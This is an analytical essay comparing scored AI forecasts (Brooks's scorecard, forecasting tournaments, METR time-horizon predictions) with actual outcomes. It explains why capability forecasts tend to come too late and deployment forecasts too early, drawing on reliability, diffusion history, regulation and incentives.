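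Earlier software for detecting breast cancer on mammograms spread widely without helping patients. The FDA approved it in 1998, after promising trials. The public insurer Medicare began paying extra for its use in 2001, and by 2010 clinicians used it on about 74% of US mammograms. But in a study of 430,000 mammograms, clinics with the software carried out 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer. In a 2004 trial, specialists who saw the software's prompts found barely half of the cancers, while others reading the same films without it found 68%. Many of those who saw the prompts seem to have taken the absence of one as a sign that the film showed no cancer.

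Rules and insurance also keep people involved in reading scans. Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. Software that works without a physician has to meet a stricter FDA standard. Some malpractice insurers also refuse to cover its diagnoses, partly because one fault could harm many patients.

Even software that interpreted images perfectly would replace only part of a radiologist's job. In a 2012 study of three hospitals, radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images. The rest included supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. A radiologist who does no teaching or hands-on procedures would spend a larger share on images, so the figure may understate what AI could take over.

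Demand for scans has grown. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists worked faster, but imaging per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. Caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. If AI halved the time spent interpreting each image, it would save 18% of a radiologist's working time. A 25% rise in caseload would use up all of that saving, provided the other work grew in proportion. Cheaper scans explain only part of the extra demand, because an ageing population and wider insurance coverage also contributed.

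These explanations have different implications for the next ten years. New payment rules could quickly remove the legal barrier, and broader models might work across hospitals. Neither change would stop doctors from ordering more scans or automate the rest of a radiologist's work. We can't yet tell which explanation matters most, because radiologists have not relied heavily on AI. One estimate from 2024 is that only 48% used it at all.

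## Scored forecasts: which predictions came too early and which too late

Famous failed forecasts about AI, such as Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists, are a poor sample of forecasts in general. Predictions that people wrote down in advance and later checked are better evidence. They partly support the view that AI passes difficult tests sooner than forecasters expect, while machines reach paying customers later than expected. But this pattern has important exceptions, and some results depend on who scores the forecasts.

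### What makes a forecast scorable

A scorable forecast needs a date, a probability or threshold, and a rule for deciding what happened. A claim that driverless cars are just around the corner can't be proved wrong because it has no date. Good Judgment Open's *In how many US metropolitan areas will Tesla operate* (2025) meets all three conditions. It asked how many areas would have a public, commercial Tesla ride service using autonomous vehicles on 31 December 2025, and Good Judgment Open planned to settle the answer using information Tesla reported.

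A forecast is too early if the event happens later than predicted, or if progress is below the predicted level on the predicted date. It is too late if the event happens sooner, or if progress exceeds that level by that date.

Forecasters who give probabilities often receive a Brier score:

score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 2% chance scores 0.96 and one who gave it 10% scores 0.81. If it doesn't happen, their scores are 0.0004 and 0.01. A single result is weak evidence about either forecaster, because events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten.

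A forecast can depend more on the rule for deciding the outcome than on the technology. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains how he estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. Mayland is a superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests. The institute that awards the prize waits at least two years after a solution is published, so a proof published in 2026 could not count before 2028. He therefore gave a 2% chance for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

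### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published predictions about driverless cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. He dated most of them "no earlier than" a certain year, some "by" a certain year, and a few "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050. He marks each prediction as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic.

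In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that his predictions had held up well but that he had been "a little too optimistic". In a mid-year update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), he settled seven more early, which left 19 open, none of them due before 2030.

| Prediction made in 2018 | Situation in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities: no earlier than 2028 | Waymo served 15 metropolitan areas in October | Almost certainly accurate |
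| A driverless taxi with free choice of pick-up and drop-off in a major US city: no earlier than 2032 | Waymo had offered something similar in San Francisco by the end of 2024, with remote help | Disputed |
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning: between 2023 and 2027 | Large language models became prominent in 2023 | Accurate, by his scoring |
| A conversational agent with long-term context: laboratory version no earlier than 2023, in use in 2025 | Not achieved, in his view | Too optimistic |
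| A robot that carries a package from a van into a house: in use no earlier than 2028 | No plausible demonstration by mid-2026 | Accurate, but he expected faster progress |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available: between 2030 and 2040 | Suction grippers had improved much more than robot hands | Open |

The wording of the predictions favours Brooks. Of his 18 predictions about driverless, electric and flying cars, 17 say only that something will not happen before a certain year. Such a prediction fails only if the technology arrives before that year, and it still counts as accurate if the technology arrives decades later or never. Brooks can therefore score well and still find that he was too optimistic. For example, he predicted that robots that help elderly people wash and get out of bed would arrive no earlier than 2028, and he now thinks they will take much longer.

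He correctly predicted that something big would appear and that someone would already have published the key ideas, but he admits that he did not foresee language models. At the start of 2023 he thought the big development might be neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules. A strict scorer could also reject his claim to success, because language models are a form of deep learning and he had predicted something beyond it.

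Readers have accused Brooks of scoring leniently. In a Hacker News discussion, *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, started by calvinfo, one commenter called his treatment of Waymo "pretty heavy handed rules lawyering". He doesn't count Waymo as truly driverless because remote staff sometimes advise the cars. He uses a separate label, "hemming and hawing", for technology that seems to have arrived early but isn't what companies originally promised. Other commenters defended him, arguing that the companies had changed the meaning of "self-driving".

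Brooks is right that the original promises did not include remote helpers. But he wrote in January that companies were believed to need them every few miles, which fits reports about Cruise in 2023, whereas Waymo's figure for California in 2026 is about once every 206 miles. In his mid-year update he agreed to count services with remote help, but only for his prediction about the 50 cities, which he was going to get right anyway. Under the same definition, his prediction about free choice of pick-up and drop-off would probably be about eight years too pessimistic. His remaining defence is that Waymo still sometimes chooses where passengers get in and out.

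The commenter made a similar complaint about home robots. Brooks had predicted that no lab would demonstrate, before 2026, a robot that could get around almost any US home, including its steps and clutter. When he judged that none had appeared, he excluded small four-legged robots because they are unsafe around children and can do nothing useful in a home, though neither condition was in the original prediction. Someone replied that such robots scramble over clutter instead of finding a way around it, which would be a fairer reason to exclude them.

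In 2025 Brooks added five predictions for the decade ending on 1 January 2036. He predicts that humanoid robots' "deployable dexterity" will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands, and that walking humanoids will remain too unsafe to be close to people unless engineers invent new kinds of mechanical systems. He also expects that developers will surround language models with mechanisms that control what they can do, and that new kinds of artificial neurons will produce promising research but no clear winner. The other two predictions concern quantum computers and driverless cars. The predictions have a date but no thresholds, so Brooks will have to use his own judgment in 2036 to score terms such as "pathetic".

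Part of Brooks's prediction about driverless cars already looks doubtful. He said that only Waymo and Zoox would determine whether they succeed in the United States, and later added that Tesla was not on a path to a real service. By mid-November 2026, Tesla had more driverless cars registered in Texas than Waymo, though some may not have been carrying passengers.

### The 2022 tournament

A contest with many forecasters and fixed questions avoids some of these problems. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects including AI, climate change and nuclear weapons. They made predictions on 172 questions, and the outcomes of 38 are now known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the AI results that occurred.

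| Result | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score AI reached on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score AI reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

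Experts and superforecasters both thought all four results were unlikely, and the superforecasters were further off. Anyone who underestimated language models would probably have missed all four, so this is weak evidence that experts forecast AI better than superforecasters do. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The median forecast for how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024 was 0.60 million tonnes among experts and 0.32 million among superforecasters. The machines captured 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, compared with forecasts of $3.50 and $4.50. Both technologies require companies to build expensive equipment, so these errors resemble the missed targets for driverless cars and humanoid robots.

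Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but not clearly better than extending the trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Their success on these questions doesn't show that they would have predicted the AI scores.

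### Short-range forecasts of AI software

More recent forecasts of test scores have been much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* evaluates the forecasts of 421 survey respondents, most of whom found the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. The respondents were unusually bullish, and half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every job better and more cheaply than people.

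| Measure at the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
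| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who named computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. The high one may partly reflect a faulty test, since OpenAI's audit in February 2026 found flaws in many of the SWE-bench Verified problems that models kept failing. The FrontierMath forecast was less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 soon raised the starting score from 2% to 24%.

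The biggest surprise was revenue, which was almost twice the forecast. The survey's starting figure was out of date, since the companies were already earning about $6.4 billion a year by the end of 2024. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion. Commercial use of AI therefore grew faster than even a bullish group expected.

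Some well-known forecasts from the same year were too early. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues, describes how automated AI research could lead to superhuman AI by the end of 2027. Though, like Brooks, they graded their own predictions, they estimated that progress on quantitative measures in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, a pace at which a year of predicted progress takes about 18 months. They judged most of their qualitative predictions for 2025 to be on track.

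In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months and might write essentially all of it within twelve. He didn't specify whose code or how to measure it. Even at Anthropic, which uses AI more than most companies, the share was just over 80% in May 2026, 14 months later. His prediction was too early, but a forecast of little change would have been much further off, since the share was in the low single digits at the start of 2025.

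Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey and now works at METR, made the opposite error and predicted too little progress. On 14 January 2026, when the record was about five hours, she forecast the longest 50% time horizon METR would measure by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), she reports that Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, so one more doubling in the remaining ten months would reach her median. She now expects more than 100 hours by the end of the year.

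She abandoned her original forecast before it had failed, and the 12-hour estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Her better evidence was that the model had solved 14 of 19 software tasks of more than eight hours at least once. The forecast may never be scored precisely, because 24 hours was above the range that METR could measure reliably.

### One panel's errors about software and driverless cars

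Forecasts of AI software and driverless cars often come from different people, so a difference in temperament could explain why the errors go in opposite directions. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel allows a better comparison because it regularly surveys over 330 experts and 60 superforecasters on both subjects.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters to predict the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its results at 3.1 hours, so most of the increase that the panel expected over eight months had happened within three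 weeks.

Their longer forecasts look too late as well. The median expert expected the 80% horizon to reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. METR's average doubling time for the 50% horizon since 2019 is 196 days. At that rate, the 80% horizon would rise from 1.5 to eight hours by about August 2027. For the experts to be right, growth would have to slow sharply, to well below that older trend.

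The experts were probably too optimistic about driverless cars. In mid-2025, the median expert on the panel forecast that fully driverless cars would provide 7.3% of US ride-hailing trips in 2027, up from an estimated 0.27% in late 2024. Waymo's share was still a little under 1% in late 2026, so the total would have to grow about sevenfold in roughly a year to reach that forecast. Waymo's most recent doubling took up to 17 months. Tesla could add some rides, but probably not enough to make up the difference.

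Mayland forecast 2.2% for 2027, assuming that the share would double every year, and 17.3% for 2030. He attributed much of the gap between his forecasts and the experts' to regulation and physical obstacles, and thought other forecasters might have assumed that better AI would quickly put more cars on the road. His 2027 estimate looks much closer, though even that would require somewhat faster growth than Waymo has had recently.

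The panel has also forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a reasonable cost. The experts' median forecast is an 80% chance that most panel members will agree it exists before 2100. If that happens, their median date is 2050, and the superforecasters' is 2047. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the panel's forecasts fall far short of what the leaders of AI companies predict. The panel's errors about time horizons suggest that its dates for AGI may be too late, but a forecaster can underestimate test scores and still be right that automating whole professions will take much longer.

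### Robotics forecasts still open

Few robotics forecasts have both a clear test and a date that has already passed. In early 2026, Rintamaki claimed in *The One Nine Thesis* (2026) that by the end of the year robots could handle objects in the real world at human speed with at least 90% "general-purpose reliability". One reason was that developers could improve robots in many ways at once, including through simulation, human video and data from robots in use. He pointed to a model by the humanoid maker 1X, trained with 900 hours of first-person video and 70 hours of teleoperation, and thought such quantities could grow more than a hundredfold within the year.

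The available evidence is against Rintamaki. Figure's robots completed little more than half of their household trials in September, most robots are still several times slower than people, and one of AGIBOT's robots still succeeded less than half the time after a hundredfold increase in data. But he wrote only that robots "could" reach the target, and he did not say which tasks would count, so his forecast could be judged right on folding T-shirts and wrong on turning a key in a lock. He also concedes that tests of such reliability remain primitive.

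Some forecasts for the next decade will be easier to judge. In April 2026 Denain and Rivière announced a set of robotics questions with Metaculus, a forecasting site, to accompany their study of robot production. Production counts are better for scoring forecasts than claims about general ability, although existing counts of humanoids differ by a factor of two or more. Brooks cites a humanoid company's chief executive who expects humanoids in 10% of US households by 2030. At one per household, that would be about 13 million humanoids, over 800 times the number made worldwide in 2025. Brooks himself expects no robot that can get around almost any home before 2030, even an expensive one, and no affordable one before 2035.

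### How well the pattern holds

| Subject | Date of forecast | Forecast | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI | 1950s onwards | Many dates that have now passed | Too early |
| AI tests | 2022 | Low chances of the scores AI reached by 2025 | Too late |
| AI tests | Around the start of 2025 | Medians for five benchmarks | Small and mixed |
| AI progress | April 2025 | *AI 2027*'s quantitative predictions for 2025 | Too early |
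| Time horizon | January 2026 | Cotra's median of 24 hours by the end of 2026 | Probably too late |
| Time horizon | April–May 2026 | Expert panel's median of 3.4 hours at 80% success | Probably too late |
| AI-written code | March 2025 | 90% within three to six months | Too early |
| AI companies' revenue | Around the start of 2025 | $16 billion by the end of 2025 | Too late |
| Radiology | 2016 | No need to train more radiologists | Too early |
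| Driverless cars | 2013–2019 | Carmakers' and Tesla's launch dates | Too early |
| Driverless cars | 2018 | Brooks: no free choice of stops before 2032 | Too late, if remote help is allowed |
| Driverless cars | 2025 | Expert panel: 7.3% of US ride-hailing in 2027 | Probably too early |
| Humanoids | January 2025 | Tesla to build 10,000 that year | Too early |
| Climate equipment | 2022 | Cheaper hydrogen and more carbon capture by 2024 | Too early |

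The pattern of predicting capability too late and deployment too early fits most of the rows about physical machines and some of those about tests. It fits software in use less well, because AI companies' revenue grew faster than forecasters expected and US firms predicted their own adoption of AI quite accurately. Amodei's forecast was too early by months, whereas some promises about driverless cars were too early by a decade or never came true.

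Predictions of AI capability have also often been too early when they concerned general abilities or were made decades ago. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of human-level AI for their 2012 study *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The study also concluded that experts and non-experts gave similar dates. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts later traced that result to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed, but the error does not affect the 15-to-25-year finding.

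Selection makes the record of deployment forecasts look worse than it is. Brooks keeps a list of 20 predictions about driverless cars by executives and others, mostly from 2017 or earlier. None of the 18 whose dates have passed came true. But he assembled the list to show how strong the hype had been, so we can't use it to estimate what share of all deployment forecasts fail. Hardly anyone remembers launches that happen on time. Waymo said it would open in Austin and Atlanta in 2025 and did so. It then promised five more cities for 2026, and by October it was operating in 15 metropolitan areas. The climate forecasts and the expert panel's estimate for driverless cars are better evidence of over-optimism, because the organisers chose the questions before anyone knew the answers.

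A different kind of selection affects the record on capability, because a forecast that was too late is proven wrong as soon as AI passes the test, while one that was too early stays open until its date. Cotra could see within weeks that her estimate was probably too low, but she would have needed most of the year to find out that it was too high. In the 2022 tournament, 134 questions are still unresolved. Until more of them are resolved, the scored forecasts will probably make underestimates of AI look more common than they are.

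## Explanations: why forecasts of deployment come too early

Forecasters expected driverless taxis, humanoid factory workers and automated radiology years too soon, but they underestimated how much money AI software would earn. A good explanation has to account for both errors. The main candidate explanations are that machines are unreliable, forecasters mistake demonstrations for products, organisations must change before a technology becomes useful to them, deployment faces legal and safety barriers, and companies benefit from announcing early dates.

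### The arithmetic of reliability

Small failure rates add up over many steps or many items. If a robot succeeds 95% of the time at each step and cannot recover from a mistake, it will finish a ten-step task about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). If it handles 500 items in a shift with the same success rate per item, it will fail about 25 times. The table assumes that failures are independent and that a person needs three minutes to deal with each one.

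| Success rate per step or item | Ten-step tasks finished | Failures in a 500-item shift | Human time per shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 25 | 75 minutes |
| 99% | 90% | 5 | 15 minutes |
| 99.9% | 99% | One every two shifts | 1.5 minutes |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | One every 20 shifts | 9 seconds |

In an eight-hour shift, one attendant could deal with the failures of about six robots that succeed 95% of the time, or 320 robots that succeed 99.9% of the time. The two kinds of robot would look much the same in a one-minute video.

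Raising reliability from 95% to 99.9% means cutting failures fiftyfold. If failures halve every 20 months, as METR's figures for Tesla's supervised driving system suggest, that takes more than nine years. This is close to Brooks's estimate of at least ten years from a laboratory demonstration to 99.9%. If failures halved every four months, about as fast as software time horizons have been doubling, it would take less than two years. A forecaster who expects robots to improve at the pace of software could therefore underestimate the time needed by a factor of five.

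Unreliable machines also have fewer chances to learn. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare driverless cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Both systems improved using data from their own practice, which let them practise at a higher level. This process took a few hours for AlphaZero but more than two decades for driverless cars, because developers could not let the cars practise freely in traffic before they were safe.

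Low reliability explains the delays in driverless cars and humanoid robots well, but it delays deployment mainly where errors have serious consequences or are hard to catch. Chatbots spread quickly even though they often made mistakes. Someone who asks a chatbot for a draft letter can read it and throw it away, so an error wastes a minute or two.

### Why a long time horizon is not an automated job

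Software has a similar problem. Epoch AI's *Where's my ten minute AGI?* asks why people were still writing their own emails in 2025, when the best models had a 50% time horizon of about an hour and most emails take less time than that to write.

Forecasts of deployment come too early partly because time horizons vary enormously between kinds of work. A calculation based on chess would have given the computers of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days, but this would not have shown whether they could do office work.

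The required success rate also matters. A one-hour horizon at 50% success shrinks to about 15 minutes at 80% and to less than a minute at 99%. On METR's fitted curve, the horizon is roughly inversely proportional to the required odds of success, which are 1 to 1 at 50%, 4 to 1 at 80% and 99 to 1 at 99%. A 16-hour horizon at 50%, the longest METR could measure reliably in May 2026, would be about ten minutes at 99%.

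Epoch AI cautions that there is too little data to estimate horizons at such high success rates. METR's human testers also failed about half of the hour-long tasks they tried, though partly because METR's payment scheme rewarded giving up early.

Even a model that never made a writing error could not answer every email. To reply to a job offer, it would need to know whether the recipient wants the job and when they are free. To follow up on a conversation, it would need to know what the two people said. Giving it access to a calendar is easy, but learning the rest might require recording private conversations. Many jobs similarly depend on unwritten knowledge, so a model can do each task well in a test and still be unable to do the job.

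### Brooks's four time scales

Brooks's time scales differ in length by decades, so a forecaster who confuses them can be wrong by decades too.

| Stage | How long it takes, according to Brooks | His example |
|---|---|---|
| From a research idea to a solid laboratory demonstration | 10 to 20 years, sometimes much longer | About 60 years from the artificial neurons of 1960 and earlier to language models |
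| Hype | Can take less than a year | Advertisements for AI agents covered San Francisco's buses within months |
| From a finished product to mass adoption | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware | Linux, driverless cars |
| Reshaping the economy | More than 50 years of deployment at scale | Electrification, shipping containers |

Once an idea works in the laboratory, major improvements can arrive every six months or so, in what Brooks calls a gold rush. Someone watching this phase might wrongly expect factories and households to change just as quickly.

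In *Deployment at scale takes decades*, Brooks advises readers to laugh at anyone who promises to change the world in two years with a demonstration that doctoral students are supervising. He has seen for himself how long deployment takes. In 1985 he and two French researchers independently found a way for a robot to correct its map when it recognises a place it has visited before. The method helped to found a field whose techniques now guide drones and mobile robots, but it took about thirty years to become practical.

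This explanation fits the carmakers' targets for 2020 and 2021. The carmakers had prototypes that could drive in good conditions, and they set launch dates as though the products were nearly finished. The explanation is less useful for new forecasts because the stages overlap. Waymo sells rides but still has to fix how its cars handle roadworks, so it is partly in the third stage and partly in the first.

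Brooks claims that software typically takes 20 years or more to scale up, but ChatGPT gained its 1.2 billion weekly users in less than four years. If mass adoption means regular use by a large share of the public, the claim is wrong in this case by a factor of at least five. His main example, Linux, also makes adoption look slow because he measures from its start in 1991 to its adoption by Microsoft in 2012. Microsoft sold a competing operating system, so it had a strong reason to adopt Linux late.

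The evidence supports Brooks's explanation for the delay better than his estimate of twenty years. He argues that many businesses wait to see how software works for others or don't want to change their practices, which fits the low share of US firms that use AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites a study which found that in August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI but only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours involved it. Twenty years is clearly too long an estimate for people to start using a chatbot, but it could still be right for companies to reorganise their work around one.

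### How long past technologies took to spread

One of Brooks's readers suggested that these cycles are getting shorter, and that generative AI might need ten years where earlier technologies needed 20 to 50. Brooks dismissed this as the "this time is different mistake". Historical data support the reader's view more than Brooks's.

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo) extended this kind of analysis to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years. The lag is an estimate of how long after its invention a technology arrives in a country, based on how its use later grew.

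| Technology | Invented | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 years |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 years |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years |

On average, the lag is about 1.1% shorter for each year later a technology was invented, so it halves roughly every 62 years. For technologies invented after 1990, it shrinks by 5.7% a year, but that figure comes from only three generations of mobile network.

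The newest technologies probably seem to spread faster than they do, because the slow ones are not in the data yet. For example, a technology invented in 2009 that needs 40 years to reach most countries cannot appear yet. Fink and colleagues also measure mobile networks by the number of people within range of a signal, which is access rather than use.

The arrival of physical technologies has not sped up as clearly. Electric cars took almost as long to arrive as petrol cars had, and solar power took longer than the telephone. Robots need factories, parts and repair services, so they may spread more like electric cars than like the internet. Even software that arrives quickly may still take a long time to change the way people work.

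### Electric factories and the productivity J-curve

The best-known historical case is the electric motor. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) compares the computer with the dynamo, a machine that generates electricity. David wrote for economists who wondered why productivity growth had been disappointing during a wave of innovation in microelectronics.

New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but according to History News Network, an observer in 1900 would have found little sign that electricity was making business more efficient. A steam-powered factory ran on one large engine. Belts, all running at the same speed, carried its power to every machine, so owners stacked the work on several floors around the engine. Switching to electric power without changing this layout brought little benefit.

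The large gains from electrification came when owners rebuilt factories around the flow of production. They also had to change how they hired, trained and supervised workers, and they learned how to do this by experimenting. This took nearly 40 years from the opening of Edison's first central generating station. David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* also rejects a purely technological explanation for the surge in American productivity in the 1920s.

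The productivity J-curve describes how such a change appears in official statistics. Suppose a company has 100 workers who produce 100 units of goods, and it then assigns ten workers to redesign the work. Output falls to 90 units, so measured productivity falls by 10%, even though the ten workers are creating something valuable. If the new methods later raise output to 120 units, measured productivity rises by a third from its low point, but the real improvement is 20%. Statistics therefore understate productivity growth at first and overstate it later.

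In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) estimated this effect for computers in the United States. When they included the unmeasured investments that went with hardware and software, total factor productivity (the output not explained by the amounts of labour and capital) was 15.9% higher at the end of 2017 than official figures showed.

Some evidence on AI fits this pattern. At the software company that told its engineers to double their output, AI helped much more in new code repositories than in old ones. McKinsey found that more large companies were scaling AI agents while the share reporting an effect on earnings stayed flat. But the J-curve should not be used to excuse every disappointing result, because in the early years of a reorganisation, a company that is succeeding can look just like one that is wasting its money.

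Reorganisation explains less of the delay in robotics. In January 2026 Robert Playter, then head of Boston Dynamics, said customers typically need two to three years to adjust their operations and get used to working beside robots, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CES2026* (2026). That adjustment period is too short to explain promises that were wrong by a decade. Humanoid makers also design their robots for places built for people, so that customers have less to rebuild.

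### Law, liability and trust

A technology that works can still be deployed late because it cannot legally replace a person or because nobody wants to be responsible when it fails. Medicare's payment rules and malpractice insurance, for example, both protect radiologists' role, and better software alone would not change them.

Risk limits what doctors use AI for. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology, by Narayanan and Kapoor, cites a survey in which most American doctors used AI for some task, such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Lack of access cannot explain the gap, because the same doctors could use AI for both.

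Narayanan and Kapoor also reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, for example by predicting whether someone will commit a crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods, and none used transformers, the design behind today's language models. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason, since complex models are harder to check. The older methods may also work about as well on small datasets, so safety may not be the only reason.

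One of their examples shows why caution can be justified. A tool from the medical software company Epic seemed to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, very accurately, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. Its developers had trained it on information that included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which partly revealed the answer.

Legal delay is hard to separate from unreliability, since California's freeway ban on Waymo and China's freeze on robotaxi permits both followed failures on the road. Tesla's case is clearer. After a year under Texas's loose rules, it had only about 20 cars in Austin operating without staff, and regulation cannot explain most of that shortfall.

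Trust can matter even where the law allows deployment. Mikell Taylor, who leads robotics strategy at General Motors, said at the same event as Playter that robots can quickly lose workers' trust if they move erratically or behave unclearly. She said companies often underestimate the effort of teaching employees how a robot perceives its surroundings and makes decisions.

### Dates that attract money and attention

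A company raising money has a reason to announce an early deployment date. Investors may prefer it to a competitor that announces a later date, and it often faces little penalty for missing the date. Brooks accuses promoters of using such promises to manipulate capital markets. He points to Hyperloop, a plan to send passenger pods through low-pressure tubes. Several companies pursued the plan, and all have since closed.

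Companies can also describe a real result in a way that makes it seem more advanced than it is. In May 2026 Google claimed that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that the prompt was thousands of lines long. Google did not release the prompt, the code or the logs, so outsiders could not check whether the agents had copied existing code. Rabanser and colleagues still count the result as evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods. Concluding that companies could now replace their programmers would require assuming much more.

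News coverage and social media favour the boldest claims. A widely shared chart shows that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, faster than Facebook, Instagram or Netflix. AI as Normal Technology objects to the comparison because social networks are of little use until other people join, and Netflix required a subscription. User numbers from the first two months also mostly reflect curiosity.

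Incentives help explain why Tesla's targets for robotaxis and Optimus have been so high, but they cannot explain every early forecast. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had a record of accuracy to protect, yet their median forecast for carbon capture was about 30 times too high. Selective coverage affects which forecasts people remember but does not cause the errors in them.

### "AI as Normal Technology" and its critics

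Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* combines most of these explanations into the fullest case for slow diffusion. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to change the economy profoundly, but over decades. In a talk of the same name, Narayanan divides the process into four stages: researchers develop a capability, companies build products from it, people start using the products, and organisations and laws adapt. In his example, language models are the capability, an AI code editor is the product, and individuals use it to make simple apps.

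Different factors limit the speed of each stage. A product needs engineering beyond the model itself. Much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so a company may have to learn by trial what AI can do for it, and privacy rules may prevent others from learning from its experience. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that improving the AI system will not remove most of these limits, because they lie outside it, so their forecast of slow change does not depend on AI progress slowing down.

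One reply is that software updates reach existing devices at once, while electrification required new wiring in every building. Narayanan and Kapoor accept the point about updates but answer that "deployment is not diffusion". Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. But use of these models rose dramatically after GPT-5 began to choose the model automatically. This supports the critics, because an update had removed a barrier that most users had not overcome themselves.

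AI may also do the work of fitting itself into an organisation, which people do at present. OpenAI, for example, sends engineers to customers such as the farm machinery maker John Deere. Part of their work is connecting systems and writing software, which agents increasingly do well. In Anthropic's robot-dog experiments, Claude at first helped people connect to the robot's sensors and later connected to them almost alone. This supports the idea that AI could handle technical integration. It is weaker support for the idea that AI could persuade a workforce to accept new roles or get a regulator to approve a robot.

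The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, objects more broadly in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years and to become capable enough to make the supposed limits irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better technical design cannot overcome external bottlenecks, but concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if such self-improvement happens. Existing estimates of the AI research loop are too uncertain to settle the disagreement.

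Past lags may also be a poor guide to AI deployment because AI differs from past technologies. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that a technology can have a gradual impact and still be different in kind from earlier ones. That is a fair criticism of the word "normal", but it does not refute the forecast of slow change. To challenge the forecast, critics need evidence that organisations are adapting faster than they used to.

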